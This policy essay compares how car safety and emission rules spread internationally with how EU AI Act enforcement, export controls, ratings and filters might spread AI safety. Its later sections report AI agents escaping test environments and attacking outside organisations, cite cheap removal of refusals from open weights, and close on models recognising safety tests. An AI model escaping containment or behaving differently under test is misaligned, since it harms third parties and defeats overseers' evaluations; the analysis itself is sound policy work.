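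Japanese companies sold some of their American models in Japan as well, and others only in the United States. The researchers compared the two groups in the American market from 2003 to 2019. Fuel economy had followed similar trends in both groups before the Japanese subsidy. Afterwards, the models also sold in Japan improved by 8.65 percent relative to the others. The same models improved by 25.2 percent in Japan, so about a third of the improvement reached American buyers, who did not receive the subsidy.

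American fuel economy rules changed at about the same time, which could have distorted the result, but those rules covered both groups. The study also found no significant effect on American companies' models. The theory predicts this, because these companies sold so few cars in Japan that the subsidy gave them little reason to redesign anything. If Japanese companies also used some of the new technology in their other American models, the comparison understates the full effect.

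The effect was larger for models that a company built mainly in one place and shipped to several countries, and for models whose American and Japanese versions had similar fuel economy before 2009. Both results fit the calculation about whether to build one design or two, since a company saves more by sharing a design when it already shares a factory and most of the parts. The formula assumes that a company shares either the whole design or none of it. In practice, a company might share a more efficient engine and still fit different tyres or gearboxes in each country, which could explain why only a third of the improvement reached the other market.

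Even that third had a large effect, because Americans bought more of these cars and drove each one more than three times as far. Ito and colleagues calculate from these estimates that the policy cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.49 million tonnes a year in the United States and 0.34 million in Japan. In a second model, which allows competing carmakers to respond, the American share of the reduction is smaller but still more than half. A safety regulator could likewise underestimate the benefits of its rule by counting only the lives saved at home.

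### When governments copy the strict rule

A carmaker that fits a costly feature everywhere spends money in the laxer market that local competitors do not. In the invented example with 100,000 cars, this comes to $20 million. If the government there makes the feature compulsory, those competitors must pay for it too, and they may find it harder to add because they have less experience with the technology. The carmaker can therefore gain by supporting the rule in its home market, even if it resisted the same rule abroad.

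After the United States announced strict exhaust limits in 1970, European governments divided according to how many cars their countries exported to America. Germany and Britain, which exported many, proposed that Europe adopt the American standards, according to *Policy Diffusion of Emission Standards* (Saikawa, 2013). France, which exported few, vetoed the proposal, and Europe wrote more moderate limits.

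Saikawa studied whether and when 129 countries adopted exhaust emission limits strict enough to require catalytic converters. Between 1980 and 2000, a country was more likely to adopt them if a larger share of its car exports went to countries that already had them. Competition between exporters also seemed to matter, since countries with few export markets and small shares in them were more likely to adopt the limits. Carbon dioxide from transport, which Saikawa used as a rough measure of local pollution from cars, made no significant difference. By 2009, 67 countries had adopted such limits, including 36 developing countries.

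China was one of them. Its carmakers had sold almost entirely to domestic buyers until the early 1990s. Managers, officials and researchers told Saikawa in interviews that companies with the necessary technology had lobbied the government to adopt the European limits, while other domestic firms strongly opposed them. The government wanted cleaner air and a more advanced car industry, and copied the European standards in 2000.

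Perkins and Neumayer (2010), in *Does the ‘California effect’ operate across borders?*, examined both whether developing countries had emission standards and how strict those standards were. They graded up to 147 countries from 0, for nothing as strict as the first European standard (Euro 1), to 4, for the equivalent of Euro 4. They calculated each country's export pressure by multiplying the value of the cars and parts it sold to each foreign market by the strictness of that market's standards, then adding up the results. They also measured the value of foreign investment in each country's car industry.

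In the 2008 comparison, a country with export pressure one standard deviation higher had 90.2 percent higher odds of being one grade stricter, which would raise an even chance to about 66 percent. The same increase in foreign investment raised the odds by 44.7 percent, which would raise an even chance to about 59 percent. These estimates control for income per person and the number of cars in the country.

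The result for exports is more convincing than the one for investment. Perkins and Neumayer followed the same countries from 1993 to 2008, which let them control for lasting differences between countries. Export pressure still predicted stricter standards the following year. Foreign investment did not, though the investment data had many gaps. Neither this study nor Saikawa's statistics can show that exporters' lobbying caused the change. A government might instead tighten its rules to prepare its companies for foreign markets, or because local factories have shown that they can build cleaner cars.

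Not every study finds that strict rules spread. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) examined the pollution-control costs that American states' rules imposed from 1977 to 1994 and found that California had at best a minor influence on other states. This is only limited evidence against Vogel's theory, because these costs mostly concern factories, where Vogel and Kagan expect a weak effect. But it is a good reason not to extend the theory from cars to regulation in general.

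### Why safety is only partly like emissions

Emission standards are easier to study than safety rules because European limits form a single series, from Euro 1 upwards, and most developing countries chose a level from it. Vehicle safety has dozens of separate rules, and a country can copy the one on seat belts while ignoring pedestrian protection, so a single grade from 0 to 4 would not describe its safety rules well. The studies also record what the law required, not how many cars complied.

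Cleaner engines need cleaner fuel, so a carmaker may have to wait for a poor country's refineries to improve before selling such engines there. Airbags and stability control work with any fuel, so in this respect safety equipment should spread more easily.

Another difference is that a cleaner exhaust, unlike many safety features, gives the driver almost no personal benefit, so companies that fit one need a law to make their competitors bear the same cost. The emissions evidence is therefore probably a better guide to soft bonnets, which protect pedestrians, than to airbags, which many buyers will pay for.

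Both kinds of equipment include parts that companies can easily vary by country. Perkins and Neumayer note that carmakers often share an engine between countries but choose the catalytic converter to suit each country's rules, because better converters cost much more. Volkswagen's Indian Polo likewise shared its body with the Polo sold elsewhere but had no airbags. A strict foreign rule is therefore more likely to improve the structure of a car sold in a lax market than the equipment bolted into it.

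No American rule requires pedestrian protection, but 102 models passed the first American pedestrian tests. Designs shared with cars sold in Europe and Japan may also explain this.

### Countries that import their rules

Australia has copied many UN Regulations with no large car exporters to lobby for them. Its last car factories closed in 2017, and it buys its cars from countries that mostly apply UN rules or build to them. Its compulsory vehicle standards, the Australian Design Rules, often use the UN text word for word. A carmaker can usually prove compliance by submitting its UN approval. The Australian government still decides whether the model may enter the market, and it adds local requirements to some rules.

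A small importer gains little from writing its own rules. If Australia demanded a unique crash test, some companies would pay for a second design and others would stop selling there. By copying a rule that its suppliers already meet, Australia gets the safer version of a car at little extra cost and prevents companies from sending the cheaper one. But copying also limits how early a country can act. Australia followed the European timetable for stability control, so it could not require it much earlier than Europe did.

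Copying also saves officials work. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, explains that European rules are detailed and available in many languages, so a country with a small administration can use them as a template. Copying may also bring in foreign technology. Dechezleprêtre, Neumayer and Perkins (2015), in *Environmental regulation and the cross-border diffusion of new technology*, estimate that tightening emission standards by one Euro step increases the inflow of foreign patents for the relevant technology by about 14 percent. The similarity between a country's rules and those of the country the patents came from mattered more than how strict the rules were. An unusual national rule may therefore attract less foreign technology than one that resembles rules abroad.

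India copied the text of UN rules but kept more control over how and when to apply them. Its Automotive Industry Standards include an offset frontal crash test and a pedestrian protection test modelled on UN ones. Manufacturers must submit a prototype to an Indian testing agency. India has joined only the 1998 Agreement, so it does not have to accept a UN approval from Europe.

India began requiring the offset crash test for new models in October 2017, nineteen years after the European Union. Unlike Australia, India has a large industry that builds cheap cars for domestic buyers, and carmakers' and suppliers' associations sit on the committee that advises the government on these standards. The Indian market is also big enough for carmakers to recover the cost of designing cars specifically for it. Both the industry's political role and the size of the market therefore made it easier for companies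 to keep selling weaker cars there until the government required the test.

### China as a rule-maker

China was copying European emission standards in 2000, but in February 2026 it became the first country to require that car doors open mechanically from inside and outside (Michigan Public, 2026). Tesla had popularised electric handles that lie flush with the door, and many Chinese companies copied them. Officials acted after fatal accidents in which electronic doors reportedly failed and trapped people inside, according to CBS News' *China banning hidden door handles on cars starting in 2027* (2026).

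China's new door-handle standard covers every door except the tailgate. Caixin Global's *China bans hidden vehicle door handles in new safety standard* (2026) reports that carmakers may still use partly hidden handles if they meet the safety criteria. The rule applies to newly launched models from 1 January 2027 and to existing ones from 1 January 2029. Analysts quoted in Transport Topics' *China to Ban Hidden Door Handles on Cars Starting in 2027* (2026) warned that it could force Tesla, BMW and Chinese electric carmakers into expensive redesigns.

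A door handle is a good candidate for a single worldwide design, because redesigning a door is expensive while a cable and a lever add little to the cost of each car. To use invented figures again, if a second door design cost $30 million and the mechanical release cost $10 per car, a company would have to sell three million cars outside China before two designs became cheaper. Tesla also exports cars from Shanghai, including most of the Teslas on Korean roads, and Ito and colleagues found the largest spillovers in models built mainly in one place. Korean buyers may therefore get the new handles without any Korean rule.

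That remains a prediction, because the rule has not yet taken effect. Even if Tesla changes its handles worldwide, China may not be the only cause, since NHTSA is investigating failures of Tesla's handles in the United States. The clearest sign of foreign interest so far comes from Australia and New Zealand. Smy's *ANCAP calls for ban on door handles used by Tesla* reports that the head of ANCAP, their joint crash-test programme, wants both countries to adopt the Chinese requirement without delay. ANCAP cannot make law, but Australia has often copied other countries' vehicle rules, so the proposal is plausible.

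China is still preparing its compulsory standards for automated driving, which will build on the regulation adopted in Geneva in June. They will cover Level 3 systems, which drive in some conditions but need a person ready to take over, and Level 4 systems, which don't need that person within the area or conditions they are built for. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the standards will also strengthen user training requirements to help prevent misuse.

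Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also says that China led the drafting of the core of the Geneva text, shared test data and submitted dozens of technical proposals. If so, China has influenced foreign rules on driverless cars mainly through negotiation. Its national standards could later add market pressure, because a foreign company that adapts its driverless cars for China will have to decide whether to use the same software elsewhere.

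Bradford doubted in 2021 that a "Beijing effect" of this kind would appear soon. She argued that the ability to regulate depends more on income per person than on the total size of an economy, and that Chinese consumers were not yet rich enough to demand as much protection as Europeans do. She also thought China would have to open its market properly to foreign companies. The door handle rule counts against part of this argument, since China acted on a risk to ordinary car buyers before any richer country did.

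Her point about foreign companies is stronger. The Brussels effect works through foreign firms that need the European market, whereas domestic brands now sell most of the cars in China. A Chinese rule may therefore spread mainly through Chinese exports. Chinese exporters already adapt their cars to UN rules for markets such as Mexico, and they can leave out a Chinese requirement wherever a second design is cheaper.

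## Whether market access and trade pressure can spread AI safety rules

The European Union already regulates AI companies much as it regulates foreign carmakers. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers AI models in Europe, wherever it is based. Apart from Mistral in France, the best-known frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Union's influence depends on whether they want European customers. People elsewhere benefit only if the companies keep the same safeguards outside Europe. Governments can also restrict trade with a country, or its access to AI chips, until it changes its rules. The United States has threatened such restrictions to weaken European digital rules, but nobody has yet used them to spread AI safety requirements.

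### Which safeguards travel with the model

A carmaker keeps one design when a second would cost more than fitting the safety feature to every car. AI developers face the same choice, but the cost of a second version depends on when they add the safeguard.

A model first learns from a huge amount of text in a stage called pre-training, which can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Suppose a European rule made companies remove from that text any instructions for growing dangerous viruses. A company that wanted to keep them for customers elsewhere would have to run pre-training twice, and few would pay for that. Later training teaches the model how to behave, including which requests to refuse. A company can repeat this stage from the same pre-trained model, so a second version costs much less. Filters that check prompts and answers run outside the model, and a company can switch them on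 or off depending on the user's country.

| Safeguard | Where the company adds it | What a laxer version for other countries needs | Likely to travel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from training text | Pre-training | A second pre-training run | Yes |
| Refusing dangerous requests | Later training | More training and a second round of tests | Probably |
| Prompt filters, age checks, labels on AI-made images | Software around the model | A change of settings | Only if the company chooses |
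| Testing for dangerous abilities, protecting the model from theft | The company's own procedures | Nothing, but the company saves little by leaving them out | Yes |

The last row has no good equivalent in cars. Once a company has tested a model for the European market, it knows the result for every other market too. Protecting the model from theft also benefits people outside Europe.

A Chinese censorship rule has already affected users abroad through an AI model. China requires public AI services to follow the government's line on political subjects, and DeepSeek trained its R1 model to avoid topics such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. After DeepSeek released the model's weights in January 2025, users in other countries got the same evasive answers. Within weeks, the American search company Perplexity had trained most of this behaviour out and published its own version. A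 safety measure such as a refusal to help with weapons would spread in the same way, and anyone with the weights could try to remove it.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, with two more years to comply for models already on the market. Every provider must document its model, inform companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable models, must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

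The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is six times the model's parameter count times the number of words or word fragments in its training text. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, which 13 independent experts drew up. According to the European Commission, signing brings less paperwork and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.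 xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025).

Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove it in some other way. The code therefore mainly constrains the companies that signed, most of which had published their own safety policies before it existed. Similarly, the American stability control rule mostly covered cars that makers already planned to equip with the system.

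The Act works much like American self-certification for cars. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, checks providers afterwards. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information, test models itself and ask providers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit is €600 million.

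Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first use of these powers in late August. The Commission wrote to more than 30 providers, asking how they protect their models, whether they allow independent tests and how they monitor models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the first letters went to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The Commission did not publish the full list of recipients, so outsiders cannot tell which Chinese companies received a letter.

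### The forecast of a Brussels effect

In August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examined whether the EU's planned AI Act would change AI outside Europe. The paper tentatively predicted that companies would apply parts of the Act worldwide and that other governments would copy parts of it. It considered worldwide application most likely among large American technology companies whose products the draft classed as "high-risk", such as software for choosing job applicants. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules for general-purpose models later, so the forecast was about a somewhat different law from the one that passed.

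Since then, companies have often treated Europe as a separate market, at least for features. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the European Union until July, after the Irish data protection authority said it had not received enough information. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe from mid-2024 to March 2025 in a dispute over training on Europeans' posts. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms.

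All three companies eventually launched in Europe, which suggests that they did not want to give up European customers. The delays are weak evidence about the effect of the AI Act's safety duties, because the companies were mainly worried about privacy and competition law. But they show that a company can cheaply withhold a feature from one region while selling the same model elsewhere. A carmaker that left Europe for nine months would have idle factories and unsold cars.

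Italy's dispute with OpenAI led to one change for Italian users and possibly another for users everywhere. In March 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks. To return, OpenAI added an age check for Italian users. Days before ChatGPT came back, OpenAI also let users everywhere keep their conversations out of its training data. The company may have planned that option anyway, but it was simpler to offer to everyone than the age check.

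Other governments have passed laws that resemble parts of the Act. South Korea's, in force since January 2026, sets duties for AI with a high impact on people's lives and for models trained with very large amounts of computation. California passed Senate Bill 53, a law on frontier models, in September 2025. A month earlier, OpenAI had asked the governor to treat companies that signed the European code as complying with California's rules. Exporting carmakers have lobbied at home in a similar way, but OpenAI mainly wanted to avoid a second set of duties. The final law did not accept the code as a substitute.

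The forecast has therefore been more accurate about other countries' laws than about products, though even with laws it is hard to separate European influence from the alarm ChatGPT caused worldwide. No study comparable to the one on Japan's fuel economy subsidy has measured whether European rules made AI models safer for users outside Europe.

### Models that cause harm before anyone buys them

Unlike a new car on a closed test track, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) can cause harm in another country while it is being tested, as happened in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered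 three companies' systems during a security test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. It also cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that the best internal models in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the best public ones. A company might use such a model to write the code for its successor. Denying the company European customers does little to prevent harm that occurs before it has a model to sell.

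Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these cases. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. A Commission official replied that the office would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once an escaped model affected the European market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) gives both positions, drawing on Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

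The official's argument makes sense as policy, but the Act defines placing on the market as supplying a model in the course of business, and a company whose model escapes has not supplied it to anyone. The Commission has a better argument when a company later sells the same model. It told Soares that a provider must manage the risks of an advanced model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A sale could then make earlier carelessness a breach, but this argument does not cover a model that the company never releases.

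Pistillo describes a way the Act could apply to models that a company uses internally after testing. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use in the Union. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act), a provider's own model counts as placed on the market once the provider builds it into such a system. The Act could therefore apply if a company gave an unreleased coding agent to staff in a European office. It might also apply if the agent ran in California and European staff used its output.

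A separate exemption, Article 2(6), covers models that a company develops and uses only for scientific research. Pistillo reads it narrowly, because the Act treats research aimed at products differently. He compares it with European chemicals law, which gives special treatment to scientific research done under controlled conditions on less than a tonne of a substance a year. By that analogy, training a small model to study deception would be exempt, but using a large one to improve the company's next product would not.

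Pistillo considers the question open, and his reading has gaps. The same recital excludes a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could also try to avoid the Act by keeping both the agent and its output away from its European offices.

The Commission may soon test its reading of the law in formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that these could open that month or in January. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information so far and was assessing the replies. It has not found that either company broke the law. Soares reports that the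 Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an earlier escape, in May, involving the software library RubyGems.

A developer's home government has a simpler claim to regulate what happens inside the company. California requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Illinois has gone further by stating that development can trigger its law, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a commentary by the legal writer Zhang Ying. Zhang advises Chinese companies to build legal compliance into training and testing now, because she expects regulation to move in that direction. Her advice is a small sign that foreign rules can influence Chinese developers before anyone enforces them, but it doesn't show that companies have followed it.

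### Models that cross borders without an importer

A government can keep out an unsafe car by stopping it at the port or refusing to register it. But people can download an open-weight model from a server in another country, without paying or having a contract with the developer.

The Act does cover such models. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but BDO's *Navigating the AI Act* explains that they lose these exemptions if the model poses systemic risk. A foreign provider of such a model must appoint a representative in the Union. If the provider ignores the rules, the Commission's power over it depends on what it could lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud computing there, so it has business at risk. A developer with no European staff, customers or bank account risks much less, and it may earn nothing from European downloads.

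In January 2025, DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. But Italians could still download the model and run it on their own computers, or use it through another company's service.

Regulators can pressure intermediaries instead. They could ask Hugging Face to remove a model, or cloud companies to stop offering it, and most large businesses would then probably avoid it. This would reduce ordinary use but not stop a determined criminal, who needs only one copy. The rules for companies that adapt a downloaded model also leave a gap. Under the European Commission's guidelines, such a company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computation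 that went into the original, and making a model stop refusing harmful requests takes far less.

Meta has itself tried to keep some open-weight models out of the European Union. In September 2024 it released Llama 3.2 under a licence that gave people and companies based in the EU no right to use the versions that could process images, and it did the same with Llama 4 in 2025. The licence could deter a company with a legal department, such as a bank, but it could not stop people in the EU from obtaining the files.

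### American pressure on European rules

The United States has pressed the European Union to weaken its digital rules, as it has with car standards. In April 2025 the American mission in Brussels urged the Commission to drop the AI code of practice. In August President Trump threatened to impose new tariffs and limit exports of American chips to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. That December his trade office named European companies that could face retaliation, including Mistral and the software group SAP.

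The rules for general-purpose models have so far stayed in place. The code was published in July 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate duties for high-risk uses, but European companies had also asked for a delay, so the proposal is weak evidence of American influence. Any effect of trade pressure on enforcement is harder to see, because the Commission might choose a smaller fine or a longer deadline during a tariff dispute without giving the dispute as the reason.

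Europe also has less leverage over AI developers than over carmakers. If Ford refused to meet a European crash rule, buyers could choose a Renault or a Volkswagen. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withdrew their best models, many European companies would have to accept weaker ones or turn to Chinese developers. The EU's threat to close its market is most credible against a single product or company that customers can replace.

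### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way for many countries to use market access together to spread AI safety rules. Governments would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI, and a new International AI Organization would check whether each country's regulators enforced them. The organization would certify countries and leave the inspection of companies to national officials, which should make it easier for governments to protect their companies' secrets.

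Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them specialised chips. The organisation might eventually require both measures as a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with uncertified ones would risk losing its own. Governments are usually tempted to leave the cost of punishing a rule-breaker to others, but under this plan they would have to act together to avoid imposing the punishment.

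Aviation is a working precedent. American officials assess whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add new flights to the United States. That rule is easier to enforce because an airliner has a registration number and must land at an airport, whereas a customs officer looking at a shipment of pumps cannot tell whether an engineer designed them with an uncertified model. Vogel and Kagan expected strict rules to spread less easily when they concern how a company makes a product, as this import ban would. Governments could more easily enforce the ban against direct sales of AI services, because those sales leave records of contracts and payments.

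Chips are easier to control than software because very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them in the United States, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and both the designs and the factories depend on American, European and Japanese technology. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Unlike the proposal, these controls were meant mainly to limit China's military power, and they do not let a Chinese company get chips by passing a safety test.

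The US government has relaxed its chip export controls in exchange for money. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier export limits. By August it had agreed to allow those sales in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25 percent share. These deals at least show that the government can attach conditions to chip exports.

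Smuggling weakens chip restrictions as a way to press countries into adopting safety rules. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At that rate, 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Losing legal access to chips would therefore not stop an uncertified country from training such models, though it would still hurt developers of the strongest models, which need many times more computation. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, and running a downloaded model takes far fewer chips than training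 one.

Trager and colleagues expected that the threat of losing access to AI markets would give every country a reason to join. China has responded to the existing controls by supporting its own chipmakers and, in 2025, by discouraging its companies from buying the H20 chip after Washington allowed its sale again. China can also apply trade pressure itself. When it tightened controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, in October 2025, it and the United States soon agreed to suspend some of their newest restrictions for a year. A country this large can bargain over the terms of certification or refuse it. The United States might do the same; in September 2025, an American official told the United Nations that his government rejected centralised international control of AI.

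The plan would probably work better on smaller countries that want to host data centres. They need imported chips, have little power to retaliate and could gain investment by adopting the standards. A safety condition would also be easier to enforce on rented chips than on sold ones, because a cloud company can cut off a customer who violates it.

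## Whether ratings, insurance and joint promises can spread AI safety practices

Ratings and joint promises got safety equipment into cars without any government closing its market, but mostly equipment that buyers were glad to have. Customers want some AI safety measures too, but the measures meant to prevent a large attack or an uncontrolled model mainly protect people other than the customer, much as a soft bonnet protects pedestrians.

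### Which measures customers will pay for

A company that lets an AI agent pay its invoices wants the agent to pay the right suppliers and to ignore instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email, an attack known as prompt injection. If another developer's agent does either better, the company can switch. But the company gains almost nothing when the model refuses to help a stranger grow a virus, and it loses something if the model also refuses to help the company's own biologists.

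| Measure | Who mainly benefits | Will competition spread it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer mistakes, resistance to prompt injection | The customer | Yes |
| Protecting the model from theft | The developer, and anyone a thief might harm | Up to what the model is worth to the developer |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Mostly outsiders | Weakly |
| Filtering requests for help with weapons | Outsiders | Weakly, and less if the filter blocks honest work |
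| Removing dangerous material from training | Outsiders | Weakly |
| Pausing until safeguards are ready | Everyone, including rivals' customers | No |

The prediction about filters was too pessimistic for the leading American companies. Anthropic added filters to block help with biological weapons to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added similar protections to ChatGPT's agent two months later. No law required these measures, and neither company had proof that its model could help a novice make a weapon. The companies' published policies, their reputations and the prospect of regulation probably influenced them more than customers did.

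Filters have also become cheaper to run. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that an experimental filter added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run its model and refused an extra 0.38 percent of ordinary requests. A year later, it had cut the extra computation to about 1 percent. For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, that would reduce the yearly cost of filtering from $237 million to about $10 million. But these filters run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect models that people download and run themselves.

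A developer of open-weight models has to make the model itself less dangerous. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company removed cyber-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. Moonshot said it did not want to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" by releasing the weights.

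On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5 percent. Its failure rate was therefore twice as high, at 19 percent rather than 9.5. It still scored far above its predecessor, which got 33 percent according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The precautions reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over that predecessor.

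The model seems to have lost little of its other abilities as a result. In its Kimi launch post, Moonshot reports that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 66.4 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that it also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on an outside index of general ability. A direct comparison of the two Moonshot versions on ordinary coding would be better evidence, since the full version might have scored higher.

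Competition for customers does not explain why Moonshot did it. A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI tools that generate malware and restricting those that find software flaws. Moonshot had probably made its training decisions before the draft appeared, but it may have expected such rules. Its stated aim of not extending the frontier also depends on what rivals release. If they release models that are better at hacking, Moonshot can release a better one too and still meet that aim.

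### What AI safety ratings measure

The best-known rating of AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale AI risks. Its expert reviewers grade companies from A+ to F on evidence such as published policies, test reports and survey answers. In July 2026 they graded nine companies. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where A is 4.0), followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI from the United States, DeepSeek from China and Mistral from Europe failed.

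The grades by subject fit the prediction about who bears the harm. Converted to numbers, the nine companies' grades average 1.3 for current harms, many of which affect users, and 0.4 for existential safety, which concerns keeping control of far more capable systems. No company got better than a D+ for existential safety, and six got an F. The reviewers may have been stricter on that subject, so the gap is only rough evidence.

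eWeek cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any model behaves in use. They mostly describe what a company does and discloses. A carmaker rated this way could earn points for owning a good crash laboratory. The index has not obviously pulled up the leader either, since Anthropic scored 2.64 in the July 2025 edition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gained about 0.2 points over the year, while Future of Life Institute reports that xAI dropped from fourth place to seventh since the previous edition.

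AILuminate, from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, is closer to a crash test because it examines the model's answers. Testers send a chatbot 12,000 secret prompts covering 12 hazards, from violent crime to weapons of mass destruction, and other models judge the replies. To be graded "excellent", a system must give unsafe answers to fewer than 12 of the prompts, or 0.1 percent. Most other grades depend on how the system compares with reference models, so the pass mark can rise as models improve. But the test mainly covers what ordinary users might ask in a single message, rather than risks such as an agent breaking into a network over several days.

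### An insurers' institute for AI

Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, proposed a permanent body modelled on IIHS, the American insurers' crash-test institute. It would develop new tests as AI models changed and publish results the public could understand. Its staff would share with regulators knowledge about AI models that only the companies now have. Frazier argued that measuring AI would provoke less political opposition than regulating it, even among senators who feared falling behind China.

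Everybody agreed on the harm IIHS was measuring. IIHS could compare its ratings with driver deaths and change a test that missed something. Frazier acknowledges that car crashes are immediate and familiar, whereas some AI harms could take years to develop. Nobody can compare a rating for biological weapons risk with deaths from AI-assisted attacks if there have been none. Computer break-ins would be a better place to start with AI ratings, because they already happen and often leave evidence.

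Frazier suggested building on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a puzzle test that measures how well a model learns new skills. A high score shows ability, which could make a model both more useful and more dangerous. A safety body would need separate tests of what a model can do and how it responds when asked to cause harm.

Repeating a test is cheaper for AI than for cars because a tester can run the same model thousands of times without destroying anything. But the result depends heavily on the tools, time and instructions the tester provides. Two teams testing the same model's hacking ability could reach different conclusions because one gave it better software, whereas two crash laboratories using the same barrier should get similar results. A rating of an open-weight model also covers only the version the developer released, and users can retrain that version.

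Customers also have to check the rating before choosing a model. Large companies and governments are the most likely to do so, as fleet buyers were for stability control. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says it is still unclear whether the companies that develop AI or the customers that buy it should be accountable for it. A customer that expects the developer to take the blame has less reason to check the rating. A government could still copy Australia's five-star rule for official cars and buy only AI models with a minimum safety grade.

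The institute would also be hard to fund. It would need experts whom AI companies can pay far more. Frazier suggested funding it through a trust financed by the largest developers, public money outside the normal budget process, or insurers, if enough of them came to sell AI cover. A trust would at least make the institute more independent than a fee for each test would, because a company could not withdraw its money after a bad result.

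### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test. An AI model can learn to recognise a safety test without anybody intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of such tests and because test scenarios often look artificial.

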